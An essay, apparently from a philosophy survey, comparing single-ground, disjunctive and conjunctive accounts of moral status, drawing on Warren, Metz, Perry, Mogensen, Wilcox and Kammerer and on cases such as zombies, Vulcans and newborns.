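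Mary Anne Warren (1997) avoids this problem by giving relationships a smaller role. She argues that no property will do as the only criterion of moral status, and proposes seven principles. The first three depend on a being's own features and the other four on its relations to others.

| Principle | What it says |
|---|---|
| Respect for life | Do not harm living organisms without good reason. |
| Anti-cruelty | Do not kill sentient beings or make them suffer unless there is no other feasible way to achieve something important. |
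| Agent's rights | Moral agents have full and equal basic rights, including life and liberty. |
| Human rights | Humans who are sentient but not moral agents have the same rights as moral agents, within the limits of their capacities. |
| Ecological | Living things that matter to their ecosystem have a stronger status than their own features would give them. So may species and habitats. |
| Interspecific | Animals that belong to a community with humans have a stronger status than their own features would give them. |
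| Transitivity of respect | Moral agents should respect one another's views about what has moral status, as far as is feasible and morally permissible. |

Warren's principles suggest that some factors are sufficient for at least a weak moral status, although according to a review in Times Higher Education, she holds that no one factor is sufficient, or even necessary. If the review is right, her account is not disjunctive. Under her principles, though, a plant qualifies merely by being alive, and a wild mouse has a further claim because it is sentient. Her account of full moral status has both a disjunctive and a conjunctive part. Moral agency is enough by itself, but a newborn qualifies only by being both human and sentient.

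Warren's interspecific principle uses sociality to raise the status of beings that already have moral status. A pet dog has a stronger status than a wild one because it lives with people, but the wild dog has moral status too. Warren's account therefore supports the claim that there are several grounds, but it doesn't show that sociality could be enough for a being that had nothing else.

Lovering (2004), in *Mary Anne Warren on "Full" Moral Status*, sees a danger in letting anything outside the individual affect its moral status. Warren says it might sometimes be wise to grant moral status to species and other parts of nature because humanity needs them to flourish. Lovering objects that a racist could similarly argue for reserving full moral status for white people, on the grounds that this would help white people flourish. Lovering also suggests Warren's best answer: principles about a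 being's own features take priority, so moral agents of every race have full rights that no appeal to anyone's flourishing can remove. The answer works, but it confirms that relations are secondary in her account.

### The capacity for relationships

Metz bases moral value mainly on sociality. He draws on a strand of sub-Saharan African ethics that he associates with the saying "A person is a person through other persons". In his account, a being's value depends on whether it could take part in a communal relationship, even if it never does. People in such a relationship identify with one another, meaning that they think of themselves as "we" and pursue shared projects. They also show solidarity by caring about one another's quality of life and helping for one another's sake. Metz says that this combination is roughly what English speakers call friendship, or love in a broad sense.

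A being can take part as a subject or an object. A subject can identify with and care for others. An object is a being that normal humans could identify with and care for, whether or not it could respond. Beings that can be both have full moral status, and those that can only be objects have partial moral status. Most adults are both. A dog is mainly an object, while chimpanzees may be subjects to some extent because they can coordinate and show sympathy. A rock cannot be an object, because nothing can make its life better or worse.

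Status also rises with the degree of the capacity, but only when the difference is large. Metz compares levels of status to orbits, and cats and dogs share one if dogs are only slightly easier to befriend. On his account, newborns have a higher status than late fetuses because they cry, look people in the eye and are easier for others to help. People with severe cognitive impairments and extreme psychopaths fall between ordinary adults and animals.

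This resembles Yuan's criterion of potential friendship but is more inclusive, since a fish that could never be anyone's friend can still be the object of some care. Metz also defines "in principle" more precisely: a being has the capacity if it could take part without a change in its nature. Sleep, drunkenness and ignorance do not remove the capacity, but a fish that would need a neural prosthesis to socialise lacks it.

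Metz, however, does not support the disjunctive account. He criticises Warren for using many grounds where one would do, and claims that the capacity for communal relationship explains by itself why humans and animals both matter and why humans matter more. A defender of several grounds can reject this claim and still adopt the capacity as one ground among others.

But it is unclear how independent that ground would be. Only a being whose life can go better or worse can be an object of solidarity, so the lower tier of Metz's account may just pick out beings with a welfare. Metz thinks that only sentient beings qualify, but *Sentience, communal relations and moral status* argues that his theory extends further than he thinks. If Metz is right about what his theory implies, a mouse's suffering would seem to be reason enough to spare it, without adding that people could befriend it.

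### Do relationships bind outsiders?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an objection from Jeff McMahan to question relational accounts. If a human infant matters only because it belongs to our community, a visiting Martian would have no reason not to kill it, although moral status is supposed to bind every agent. By the same logic, humans would have no reason to spare an infant ape.

This objection is strong against Kittay's account. A Martian is not the infant's parent and need not care that someone else is. Kittay could reply that everyone has a reason to respect the bond between parent and child. But that might be a reason to spare the infant for the parents' sake, whereas moral status requires a reason for the infant's own sake.

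A capacity for relationships is a better ground because it belongs to the being itself. An infant that humans could love has this feature no matter who encounters it, so the Martian can have the same reason as anyone else to leave it alone. The hermit and the prisoner also keep their moral status.

Metz's version gives all agents the same reasons, but those reasons still favour beings who could befriend humans, because it measures every being by its capacity for relationships with normal humans. Molefe (2017), in *A critique of Thad Metz's African theory of moral status*, imagines Martians who share a way of life and care for one another as we do, but who for some biological reason can never interact with humans. On Metz's account, they would have no moral status. This verdict is as hard to accept as the one in Bensinger's similar case of sociable aliens who cannot stand human company.

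Metz anticipates such a case. He says that if he had to choose between rescuing an alien who could befriend us and one who could not, he would have more reason to save the first, and that a difference in moral status might explain this. Ordinary partiality towards possible friends might also explain it. In any case, a reason to rescue one alien first does not show that the other has no moral status.

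The obvious repair, which Metz considers but does not adopt, is to count the capacity for communal relationships with anyone, human or not. This would answer both McMahan and Molefe, since the Martians would qualify and every agent would have reason to respect them. But it would weaken one of the theory's main attractions, its explanation of why a severely impaired human has a higher status than an animal with similar mental abilities. Metz argues that normal humans are better able to befriend the impaired human, and he cites as evidence that we do more for such people than for animals. If relationships with other species counted equally, how easily humans can befriend a being should no longer decide its status.

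Molefe doubts that explanation. People do more for their own families than for strangers without thinking that strangers have a lower status. Molefe also imagines a wealthy employer who does far more for her pet than for her maid's mentally impaired daughter, which would not show that the pet has the higher status.

So the amended capacity is the best form of sociality for a disjunctive account to use, but it still lacks a test case like Artemis. Such a case would need a being that is social, feels nothing and cannot govern itself by reasons. Metz's subjects do not fit, because sympathising with others and acting for their sake seems to require either feeling or reflection. Ants might fit, if they feel nothing, but it is doubtful that their close cooperation alone would make it possible to wrong them.

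## The case for requiring several features together

Defenders of a conjunctive account doubt that any single feature, such as cooperation in ants or agency in a robot, is enough for moral status. They think each feature seems to ground moral status only because the known beings with that feature usually have others too. The best evidence for this comes from imagining two beings, one with consciousness and almost nothing else, and one with everything except consciousness.

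### The filter feeder and the zombie

Mogensen is not sure whether a filter feeder on the seabed that hears only a muffled tone has a higher moral status than an otherwise similar unconscious organism growing beside it. Declan Smithies thinks a blob on the ocean floor with only occasional experiences of brightness clearly has no moral status, because nothing could make its life go better or worse. Both positions fit the view Lee (2018) defends in *Is consciousness intrinsically valuable?*, that consciousness in itself is neither good nor bad.

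Chalmers tests our attitudes to zombies with a series of trolley problems, in which you choose which of two tracks a runaway trolley takes, killing whoever is on it. He strongly judges that you should save one conscious human rather than one zombie, so consciousness makes some difference. He would also save one human rather than five zombies, though less confidently, which suggests that zombies lack full moral status. To test whether they have any, he asks whether you should save one conscious chicken or a planet of zombies. People disagree about this case, and his own intuition is unclear. In practice he would kill the chicken, partly because he is unsure and partly because he thinks rationality and agency arguably have some moral weight without consciousness.

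Chalmers thinks a Vulcan, a being with consciousness and agency but no feelings, matters about as much as a human. If consciousness and agency each count for little alone, and their values simply add up, a Vulcan should matter only a little. Kagan calls the assumption that features add up in this way the additive fallacy. The conjunctive account explains how a Vulcan could matter much more, because it holds that neither feature adds value without the other. Chalmers could answer that a Vulcan is more conscious than a filter feeder. Mogensen replies that philosophers dispute whether consciousness comes in degrees, and that even those who think it does are unsure what the degrees would consist in.

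Lee (2025), in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, questions the verdict on the filter feeder. Lee holds that consciousness makes a being capable of having a welfare, and imagines a creature called Zero that can only ever see grey and for which nothing can be good or bad. Zero might have no welfare level at all, as the number three has no value for electric charge, or it might have a welfare level of exactly zero, as a photon has a charge of zero. Lee prefers the second description. Similar creatures could each have a single unchanging experience, ranging from very pleasant to very painful, with Zero in the middle. All the others would clearly have a welfare, and it would be odd if only Zero lacked one.

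On this view, the filter feeder has moral status and seems not to matter only because nothing is ever at stake for it. But moral status that can never give anyone a reason to act is hard to distinguish from no moral status.

A more damaging objection is that the filter feeder lacks sentience as well as agency. If its tone became agonising, it would seem to matter a good deal, although it still could not reason or choose. The two cases therefore suggest that moral status requires something besides consciousness, but not necessarily rational agency. Similarly, if Chalmers had to exclude blobs, he would say that a being has moral status if its consciousness involves feeling, thinking or acting. That is a disjunctive account with consciousness as an added requirement.

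The best conjunctive reply is that agony already combines experience with motivation, since whoever feels it is moved to want it to stop. Perhaps what matters is this combination, and rational agency is just a sophisticated form of motivation. Luke Roelofs proposes such a view, motivational sentientism, on which a being has moral status if it has conscious states that motivate it. This gives the intuitive verdict in each case so far, since it includes Vulcans and the creature in agony but excludes the filter feeder and the zombies. One could also call it a single-ground account whose ground has two parts.

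Chalmers worries that it excludes pure thinkers, imaginary beings that think consciously about mathematics or philosophy but have no sensations, feelings or motivation to act. He thinks that killing one would be comparable to killing a human. But a pure thinker presumably wants to go on thinking, and Chalmers is not sure that it could lack even that desire.

### Consciousness as an enabling condition

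Someone can accept these verdicts and still treat consciousness as only an enabling condition, without which a being's autonomy earns it no respect. Lee makes a related point about welfare by comparison with weight. An object's weight depends on its mass, but far from any source of gravity it has mass and no weight. On this view, autonomy is like mass, consciousness is like gravity, and respect is like weight.

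The comparison is imperfect because stronger gravity makes things heavier. If consciousness is only an enabling condition, more of it should make no difference to a being's status, just as a promise is no more binding because you were freer to refuse it. If consciousness is one of the grounds of status, and status comes in degrees, more of it might raise a being's status.

Godfrey-Smith (2023) defends a version of the enabling-condition view in *Boundaries of Consideration*, a lecture about which living things deserve moral concern. He argues that agency, in the modest sense of responding to one's surroundings to seek one's own good, is much more widespread than sentience. When experimenters played the sound of a flying bee to evening primroses, the flowers made their nectar sweeter within three minutes, apparently an adaptation for attracting pollinators. Godfrey-Smith doubts that plants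 feel anything, and he holds that agency does not matter without sentience. But he thinks it matters a great deal in complex sentient beings like us, for reasons beyond how our lives feel.

He finds a similar restriction in two recent books about animals. Christine Korsgaard builds on Kant's idea that beings who choose their own good have claims on one another, but she extends these claims only to animals that feel pleasure and pain. Martha Nussbaum defines injustice as the wrongful thwarting of a creature's striving, but she also limits this to sentient creatures.

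Godfrey-Smith thinks that all sentient beings have interests worth considering, so his account of moral status in general is not conjunctive. He requires both features only for a further claim, to have one's choices respected. He admits that it is not very systematic to give agency great weight in some beings and none in others. He replies that people draw moral boundaries rather than discover them, and that respect for autonomy developed as a way of organising human social life, which is very remote from plants. This is a weaker reason for giving no weight to the agency of zombies, which could vote, sign contracts and argue about ethics. Chalmers suggests that consciousness enables other things to have value, because things are meaningful only to a conscious being, and this reason applies to zombies as well as plants.

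Autonomy may require consciousness, in which case there are no unconscious autonomous agents to disagree about. On one theory, a mental state becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised subsystems at once. Mogensen points out that an agent may need an arrangement like this to take account of all its reasons. He is more persuaded by an argument from blindsight. People with this condition have no conscious vision in part of their visual field, but they can often guess correctly what is there. They do not seem justified in believing their guesses, apparently because they have no experience of the objects. If justified belief requires conscious experience, a being without it could not be rational in the way that autonomy demands. The claims "autonomy is enough" and "autonomy is enough in a conscious being" would then apply to exactly the same possible beings.

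Mogensen doubts that this would settle the matter. Even if zombies are impossible, we can describe them without contradiction, and a moral theory should arguably give the right answers about them. Similarly, he argues, a theory of what people owe their parents should give sensible answers about what I would owe if I had been born to different parents, even if I could not have been. If an imagined zombie has autonomy and still does not matter, then autonomy alone is not enough to make a being matter.

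### Organic unities and composite goods

A familiar idea in the theory of value is that two things can be worth little apart and a great deal together. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, and he called such wholes organic unities. For example, he thought that a beautiful object nobody ever sees and mere consciousness each have little value, but that consciously enjoying a beautiful object is one of the best things there is.

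Derek Parfit made a similar suggestion about welfare in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He thought hedonists and objective-list theorists might each have found half of the truth. What is good for someone might be to enjoy, or strongly want, something worthwhile in itself. On this view, neither a lifetime of pleasure in worthless things nor a joyless achievement would benefit anyone.

Moore was writing about how good things are, and Parfit about what benefits a person, not about who has moral status. Their examples make the conjunctive account more credible by showing that features can matter together without mattering separately, but they do not show that the grounds of moral status work this way. To reach that conclusion from Parfit's suggestion, we would have to add that only beings with a welfare have moral status. A being that could enjoy things, but never anything worthwhile, would then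 seem to have no moral status.

Pain is a problem for this argument. Parfit's suggestion concerns what is good for someone, but a mouse in agony is badly off whether or not anything worthwhile or worthless is involved. So the mouse has a welfare without needing a second component. Mogensen notes that philosophers have developed theories of what is bad for us much less fully than theories of what is good for us. A defender of the composite view could try to develop such a theory, but it is hard to see what would have to accompany agony to make it bad.

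### What Feinberg, Steinbock and Anderson require

Few philosophers require several features for any moral status at all. The three best-known examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concern something more demanding.

| Philosopher | What the being needs | What it needs this for |
|---|---|---|
| Joel Feinberg | Sophisticated intellectual capacities and sophisticated emotional ones | Full moral status |
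| Bonnie Steinbock | Consciousness, and being someone's child | Rights at full strength |
| Elizabeth Anderson | The capacity for reciprocal accommodation with moral agents, plus further conditions | Rights |

Feinberg's list of relevant capacities includes the ability to bargain and take on duties and responsibilities, which rules out young children and nearly all animals.

Steinbock's account is less conjunctive than the table suggests. The Encyclopedia classes accounts like hers as disjunctive overall, because they also treat sophisticated mental capacities as sufficient for strong protection. Only beings without those capacities would then need to be both conscious and someone's child.

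Anderson (2004) treats reciprocal accommodation, roughly the ability of two parties to adjust to each other, as necessary but not sufficient for having rights. Whether a being meets this requirement depends on the other party. A rat cannot live on such terms with most humans, but it might with someone who loves rats, and it could then have rights against that person if it met the further conditions. Membership of human society is one further condition that, added to reciprocal accommodation, would be enough, and non-humans can belong. The resulting rights to aid and non-interference may be weaker than those that come with full moral status.

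Like Steinbock's account, Feinberg's and Anderson's leave room for a disjunctive account of moral status in general.

### Newborns and people with severe impairments

If moral status requires rational agency, nothing we do to a newborn can wrong it. If only full moral status requires rational agency, newborns can still have some moral status, but perhaps no more than dogs or rabbits. Both results conflict with what the Encyclopedia calls the commonsense view, on which infants and people with cognitive impairments, even severe ones, have full moral status if they can be conscious.

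Feinberg can still condemn infanticide, because killing a baby usually harms its parents, and if people stopped treating babies tenderly, the survivors might grow up to mistreat others. But neither reason is for the baby's own sake. Steinbock's account does better because it includes newborns and severely impaired people, who are conscious and are someone's child, but excludes dogs, which are not the children of moral agents. But the account relies on a relationship, so Steinbock has to explain why McMahan's visiting Martian should care whose child the baby is.

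A common way to include newborns is to count the potential to develop the required features. Feinberg objected that a potential president of the United States has no right to command the army. Defenders of potential answer that it often affects how we should treat people. We give music scholarships to children who could become great musicians, and we would wrong children if we did not prepare them to vote one day. These examples show that potential can strengthen a child's claim to certain kinds of help, but not that it can create moral status, because the children already matter for other reasons.

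Counting potential also gives full moral status to early fetuses, which many people will not accept, and it doesn't give that status to people whose impairments are severe and permanent. Those who could once reason might keep their status because they once had that ability, though according to the Encyclopedia it is unclear how to defend this. It also wouldn't cover people who have never been able to reason.

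Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum (2014) reply without relying on what a being will become. A novice who slowly picks out notes under a teacher's guidance is doing an incomplete version of what pianists do, not simply playing badly. Similarly, a baby who returns a parent's smile in a game is already following a rule incompletely, because the parent is raising the baby to reason. Many people who will never reason fully can do the same with a carer, who can reasonably treat full human flourishing as the standard to aim for, even if it is out of reach. A dog can flourish completely without sophisticated thought, so its owner has no such standard to apply.

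The argument gives babies and many impaired people a higher status than dogs, but it may not give them full moral status. It also relies on a different idea of flourishing for humans than for dogs, which brings back the species membership it was supposed to do without.

The simplest repair is to require only minimal agency, such as conscious motivation. Newborns seem to have this, since they cry when hungry and settle when fed, and so do many people with severe impairments. But most sentient animals probably have it too. The account would then give the same answer as sentientism in almost every real case, and it would not separate humans from fish, as Yuan's potential-friend criterion was meant to do. Requiring more agency would exclude newborns again.

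### Is it a prejudice against the unconscious?

Suppose someone locks up a zombie against its considered wishes. On the enabling-condition view, the zombie is autonomous, and its captor interferes with that autonomy just as a kidnapper interferes with a human's, but only the interference with the human matters morally. Mogensen says this resembles a prejudice, since the same thing happens to both but counts only for members of a favoured group. Bradford (2023) makes a similar charge in *Consciousness and Welfare Subjectivity*, arguing that requiring consciousness for welfare without a compelling rationale is objectionably "consciousist".

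Speciesism is the view that human interests matter more than the equal interests of other animals. Peter Singer rejects it because he thinks equal interests matter equally. Kagan has replied that, by Singer's own standards, favouring sentient beings is just as much a prejudice as favouring humans. Lee (2022) defends Singer in *Speciesism and Sentientism*. Some animals clearly have interests, since an octopus in pain is worse off for it, but no unconscious thing clearly does, and the claim is controversial even for plants. A speciesist therefore gives less weight to interests that animals plainly have, whereas someone who requires consciousness can say that unconscious things have no interests to weigh. Lee concludes that the accusation of prejudice needs much more support in the case of unconscious things, but does not claim to have proved that they have no interests.

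Lee's reply is about interests and does not carry over easily to autonomy. Anyone who calls consciousness an enabling condition grants that a zombie could be autonomous but denies that its autonomy counts. That is closer to granting that animals have interests but saying that only human interests matter, a position that Lee notes is widely rejected. To use Lee's reply, they would have to say that a zombie is not autonomous at all, perhaps because it cannot be rational. Consciousness would then be a precondition of autonomy, so there would be no unconscious autonomy for an enabling condition to exclude.

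They could instead argue that the difference between a zombie and a person is morally relevant in a way that a difference in species is not. Chalmers's idea that things are meaningful only to a conscious being supports this. The idea is persuasive about welfare, because it is hard to see how anything could be good or bad for a being to which nothing means anything. It is less persuasive about respect. If you slip meat into your vegan housemate's stew and she never notices, you wrong her without changing her experience. If someone can be wronged in this way, it is not obvious why only beings with experiences can be wronged.

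## The case for a single ground

Someone who thinks sentience is the only ground of moral status can explain why it is wrong to put meat in a vegan housemate's stew. She cares about not eating meat, and you have undermined that, whether or not she finds out. Her authority over her own life counts because it matters to her. In *Dignity Beyond the Human* (2023), Perry develops this kind of answer into a general argument that one ground can explain everything the others were supposed to explain. Perry's *Why Sentience Should be the Only Basis of Moral Status* (2024) makes the same case against accounts that add agency, empathy or sociality to sentience.

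### Perry's redundancy argument

The single ground in Perry's account is the capacity to value. A being has this capacity if it has experiences that matter to it, so the capacity amounts to sentience, though Perry stresses the whole range of feelings, not just pleasure and pain.

Every theory has some basic ideas that it cannot explain in terms of anything else. Perry follows the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer in holding that each basic idea counts against a theory, while ideas that follow from the basic ones do not. If the capacity to value can explain why agency and friendship are important, then treating them as further grounds adds basic ideas to the theory without explaining anything new.

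Many things, such as medicine or the ability to run fast, are valuable because they help us get something else. We value other things for their own sake. People admire the ancient red cedars in Vancouver's Lighthouse Park for their age, size and beauty, not just for the fresh air. Perry thinks even this value depends on there being someone who can value the trees. So there can be a serious reason not to vandalise a cedar even though nobody can wrong it.

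The same argument applies to agency. We let people make bad choices, such as smoking, and only an agent can live by a plan of her own making, which suggests that agency has a value of its own. In Perry's example, Owen likes tofu curry and uses his agency to shop for the ingredients. He may never think about his agency, but it is valuable to him because it lets him live in ways he finds valuable, and that is why we should defer to his choices. Similarly, a jealous rival who breaks a pianist's fingers wrongs the pianist by damaging an ability the pianist values. A pianist who never cared for the piano may still be wronged, because she may want to use her fingers for something else, such as playing badminton.

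Korsgaard once gave a Kantian argument for the opposite view, that things have value because we rationally choose them, so every explanation of value ends with agency. Perry objects that food, sex and shelter are valuable to us although we never chose to value them. This is a good reply to the view that agency is the only ground, but the disjunctive account does not need agency to explain all value.

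The disjunctive account needs an example of a being whose agency matters although it feels nothing. Perry imagines a version of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, that follows moral principles but has no desires, motivation or emotions. Perry thinks that this HAL could be useful or dangerous to others but that nobody could wrong it. That is plausible, but this HAL also has no projects for anyone to thwart, whereas Mogensen's Artemis does. Anyone who thinks that killing Artemis would wrong her will say that Perry's account doesn't explain why, and the account's simplicity is an advantage only if it explains as much as the disjunctive account.

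Some ordinary people raise a similar doubt. Suppose a woman grew up believing that her husband should make all her decisions, and she does not mind when he overrules her. Perry could say that she should value her agency because it would help her get other things she values. But if her husband chooses well, it might not help, and he still seems to show her too little respect.

If Perry is right, there is no basic moral division between persons and other sentient beings. People with profound cognitive disabilities have the same kind of status as everyone else, and so do dogs and shrimp, if shrimp are sentient. Perry concludes that we should favour the interests of animals far more often than we do.

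### The cactus and the laptop

Once a philosopher allows a second ground, others may ask for a third. Some environmental ethicists think that being alive is enough for moral status, because plants have interests too. Perry examines what he takes to be their best account of those interests, on which a trait is good for a plant if natural selection favoured it for what it does. A cactus has spines because they kept animals from eating its ancestors, so on this account spines are good for it.

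But laptops seem to qualify as well. Designers choose a laptop's parts because they help it run software, much as natural selection favours spines because they aid survival. Requiring that a thing maintain itself does not exclude laptops, since they run diagnostics and remove malware. Perry concludes that anyone who includes plants on these grounds must also include laptops, which is absurd.

This is a good reason not to count life as a ground of moral value, but it does not apply to rational agency. A laptop cannot reflect on reasons, so a philosopher can accept rational agency as a second ground and still deny that a laptop has moral value.

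### The complaint about unity

Suppose a philosopher says that a being has full moral status if it is either cognitively sophisticated or human. This rule includes intelligent aliens, newborns and people with severe impairments, as many people would wish. But cognitive sophistication and being human have nothing obvious in common, so it is puzzling that each should give a being the same moral status. The philosopher seems to have added "or human" only to include people the first condition left out. If we can extend a rule whenever we dislike its results, the rule does not explain why its results are correct.

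Perry raises a related worry about accounts on which several features ground the same status. Our duties to a being are supposed to come from whatever gives it moral status, so it is hard to see how quite different features could lead to the same duties. Perry mentions this only briefly because he is mainly arguing against the view that different features give beings different kinds of status.

A pluralist can accept the point and use it as a defence. Sentience explains why we should not cause a being pain, and rational agency explains why we should not override its considered choices. These are different duties, so it is unsurprising that they have different grounds. Saying that a being has moral status then just means that we owe it something for its own sake. Similarly, one person may be a creditor because she lent money and another because a court awarded her damages, and we don't expect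 a single explanation of why both are creditors.

This defence works for "sentient or rationally agential", but not for "cognitively sophisticated or human", because both parts of that rule are supposed to give the same full protection.

Perry also argues that different kinds of status make conflicts harder to resolve. If you must harm either a human or a dog, and their statuses differ in kind, it is unclear what you should compare. Critics have said that Perry's own view has a worse problem, since it seems to imply that you should flip a coin. Perry answers that you should compare how far each harm would set back what its victim values. The human will often have more to lose, but perhaps not if the human has had a long and happy life and the dog is a puppy.

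Having one scale is an advantage, although a dog's loss and a human's are not easy to place on it. People also already weigh unlike duties, for example when keeping a promise to a friend would mean leaving an injured stranger by the road.

### Feelings or any experience at all

Defenders of a single ground disagree about what it is. In *Defending Sentientism*, Veit and Browning identify it as the capacity for good or bad feelings. Shepherd had suggested that we find it hard to imagine value without consciousness only because the two are so closely connected in us. Veit and Browning reply that Shepherd needs to show why unconscious processes would matter to the beings that have them. Simple machines already make evaluations, and people do not usually think those evaluations have moral weight.

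Shepherd also appealed to goods such as knowledge and achievement, which an unconscious being might seem able to have. Veit and Browning reply that which beings matter and what is good for them are separate questions. Knowledge could be good for a person without being good for a computer that stores the same facts.

Veit and Browning also treat cognitive sophistication, which Shepherd had tentatively proposed as relevant to moral status, as evidence of how much an animal can suffer or enjoy. This could explain why people care more about chimpanzees than about shrimp without adding a second ground. The explanation does not extend to Vulcans, because their intelligence would not be evidence of any feelings. They also objected that Shepherd offered no positive case for another ground, but Mogensen has since made one.

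Van der Deijl can include Vulcans because his single ground is consciousness of any kind, which he calls "sentience". But it is hard to explain why consciousness should matter if it need not feel good or bad.

One answer is that consciousness is valuable to whoever has it. Van der Deijl objects with the case of Constanze, whose illness keeps her in a conscious state that is worth exactly zero to her. We would still clearly wrong her if we withheld an easy cure. He adds the case of Peaks, whose wonderful and horrendous experiences cancel out. It would be absurd to say that Peaks does not matter.

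Another answer is that consciousness gives a being the capacity for welfare. But capacities can be more or less remote. Someone who has never studied Mandarin has a remote capacity to speak it, because they could learn. If only an immediate capacity counts, Constanze has no moral status until someone cures her. If a remote capacity is enough, a frozen embryo has moral status, and so does an unconscious AI system that future engineers could make conscious.

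Van der Deijl uses the case of El to test whether moral status depends on having the parts of the brain needed to feel anything good or bad. El must stay awake during surgery. She can take a drug that stops these feelings, or surgeons can remove the brain centres that produce them and put them back afterwards. Her experience would be the same either way, so it would be odd if she lost her moral status only when the surgeons removed the centres.

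Van der Deijl concludes that consciousness matters because it gives a being a level of welfare, even if that level is zero. If there is something it is like to be you, then being you is good, bad or neutral. Suppose you could either give good experiences to a conscious being whose welfare would otherwise stay at zero, or make an unconscious robot conscious and give it equally good experiences. Van der Deijl thinks it would be unfair to pass over the being that is already conscious.

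This account gives moral status to Vulcans, but also to the filter feeder, and it does not explain why a Vulcan's claims on us seem so much stronger. Van der Deijl argues only that consciousness is enough for basic moral status, which leaves room for rational agency to explain full moral status. Dreamless sleep is a further problem, because someone in dreamless sleep seems to have no experiences yet still has moral status. The natural explanation is that she has the capacity to wake up.

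### Whether agency and sentience can come apart

The choice between the accounts would matter less if no being had one feature without the others. Wilcox (2020) argues in *Animals and the Agency Account of Moral Status* that agency and sentience always go together. Wilcox uses "agency" to mean the capacity to act intentionally, which is much less demanding than rational agency.

The argument from sentience to agency starts with pleasure. On a popular theory, the taste of a cherry is pleasant to me only if I want that taste for its own sake, and not if I am a grower checking whether the crop is ripe. So a being that feels pleasure has desires. Desires move us to act when we combine them with beliefs, and even animals without full beliefs may have something that plays the same role. Rats and fish, for example, seem to navigate using mental maps. Acting on a desire together with a belief, or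 something like a belief, is acting for a reason, even without deliberation. A tennis player returning a fast serve acts for a reason, as does a distracted driver who stops at a red light and later doesn't remember it.

In the other direction, Wilcox argues that every agent can feel pleasure. Wilcox says that every agent must want something for its own sake, because the chain of wants has to end somewhere. For example, wanting to open the fridge does not move me unless I also want food. Wilcox then claims that satisfying a basic desire, one for something wanted for its own sake, produces a pleasant feeling.

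That last step is doubtful. Even if all pleasure comes from satisfied desires, some satisfied desires may bring no pleasure. A man may want his grandchildren to flourish long after his death, but he will feel nothing when they do. Artemis is also a problem for Wilcox, since she acts on her judgments about what is good and may have no desires. Wilcox doubts that a being moved by beliefs alone could exist, and he and Mogensen disagree on this point.

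### Whether rational agency requires consciousness

Even if Wilcox is right, a being can be sentient without being a rational agent. Newborns, for example, are sentient but cannot reflect on reasons. Every rational agent may still be conscious, and two theories of consciousness give some support to this.

Mogensen draws on global workspace theory to suggest that an agent may have to broadcast its reasons to many subsystems at once to take account of them all. But consciousness might be the particular process that does the broadcasting in the human brain, rather than broadcasting in general, in which case a machine could broadcast information without being conscious.

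According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when its owner is aware of it in the right way. A rational agent can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, which requires her to be aware of it. If she is aware of it in the right way, the desire is conscious, but her awareness might be too indirect. A man can work out from his own behaviour that he is jealous without consciously feeling jealous, and a machine might learn about its own states just as indirectly.

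Wilcox gives a reason to doubt that self-government needs this kind of reflection. Suppose I control my motives only by endorsing or rejecting them. What, then, gives me control over my endorsements? If it is a further act of reflection, the same question arises about that act. If I need no further reflection, it is unclear why I needed any to control my motives.

A third argument is that blindsight suggests justified belief requires conscious experience. Wilcox describes an imaginary case from Mark Rowlands that makes this less convincing. A man with perfect blindsight has no visual experience, but he catches balls and finds his way around as reliably as anyone who can see. Once he learned how reliable he was, it would be strange to deny that he was justified in believing a ball was coming towards him. Perhaps ordinary blindsight patients lack justification because they guess less reliably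 and do not trust their guesses.

At most, these arguments rule out zombies. They don't show that a rational agent must have feelings, so they don't rule out Vulcans. They would still help someone who thinks that Vulcans matter because of their agency but zombies do not. Shepherd points out that such a person must say either that agency always involves consciousness or that the two count only in combination.

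If every rational agent had feelings, the disjunctive account ("sentience or rational agency") would cover the same beings as an account based on sentience alone, and the two would differ only on why those beings matter. The conjunctive account ("sentience and rational agency") would still exclude newborns and octopuses, because they are not rational agents. All three accounts would cover the same actual beings only if every sentient being were also an agent, as Wilcox claims for his thinner kind of agency. If sociality were one of the features, it would have to accompany the others too.

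Accounts that agree about which beings matter can still disagree about what we owe them. Wilcox observes that people who base moral status on sentience usually object to interference only when it makes a being worse off. On Wilcox's account, an agent has some claim to make its own choices even when they are bad for it, though the claim is weaker if the agent cannot understand the consequences. Keeping a cat indoors for its own safety would then need some justification even if the cat were better off inside.

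### Kammerer's challenge to consciousness

Single-ground accounts based on sentience assume that consciousness matters a great deal, and so do most conjunctive accounts. François Kammerer challenges this assumption in *Ethics without sentience* (2022), arguing that if the mind is entirely physical, consciousness probably has no special moral importance. Dung answers two of Kammerer's arguments in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*.

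The first is that there may often be no fact about whether a being is conscious. Suppose human consciousness consists in broadcasting information across the brain. A rabbit's brain does something similar but not identical, and our concept of consciousness may not settle whether it is similar enough. If consciousness is the only ground of moral status, there would then be no fact about whether the rabbit has moral status. Kammerer thinks such cases would be very common and that so much moral indeterminacy is unacceptable.

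Dung replies that our concept may give us more guidance than this. For example, we expect a being that reports seeing an object to be conscious of it. Such expectations can help settle what "consciousness" refers to, just as people's rough description of water as a clear, odourless liquid helped settle that "water" refers to H₂O. Dung admits that some borderline cases will remain, but every plausible ground of moral status has them, and so do ordinary duties. You may have a duty to give $10 a month to charity and no duty to give a million, but there is no exact cent at which the duty stops.

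The point about borderline cases is convincing, but the point about our concept depends on a disputed theory of mind. Dung favours that theory partly because it preserves the moral importance of consciousness, which will not persuade anyone who doubts that consciousness is important.

Indeterminacy about consciousness is less of a problem for the disjunctive account. If rational agency is enough for moral status, then a machine with rational agency has that status even if there is no fact about whether it is conscious. This holds only if consciousness is not an enabling condition.

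Kammerer's second argument is about introspection. When you are in pain, it seems obvious from how the pain feels that it is bad. But many physicalists think introspection misleads us by making consciousness seem non-physical. Kammerer infers that we should trust introspection about the value of consciousness no more than we trust other moral impressions, some of which were badly wrong, such as the ancient Greek acceptance of slavery.

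Some physicalists are illusionists, who say that experiences lack the special qualities they seem to have. Veit and Browning, who hold a similar view, point out that illusionists such as Daniel Dennett do not deny that suffering exists. That doesn't answer Kammerer, because someone can accept that suffering exists and still ask what reason we have to think it matters.

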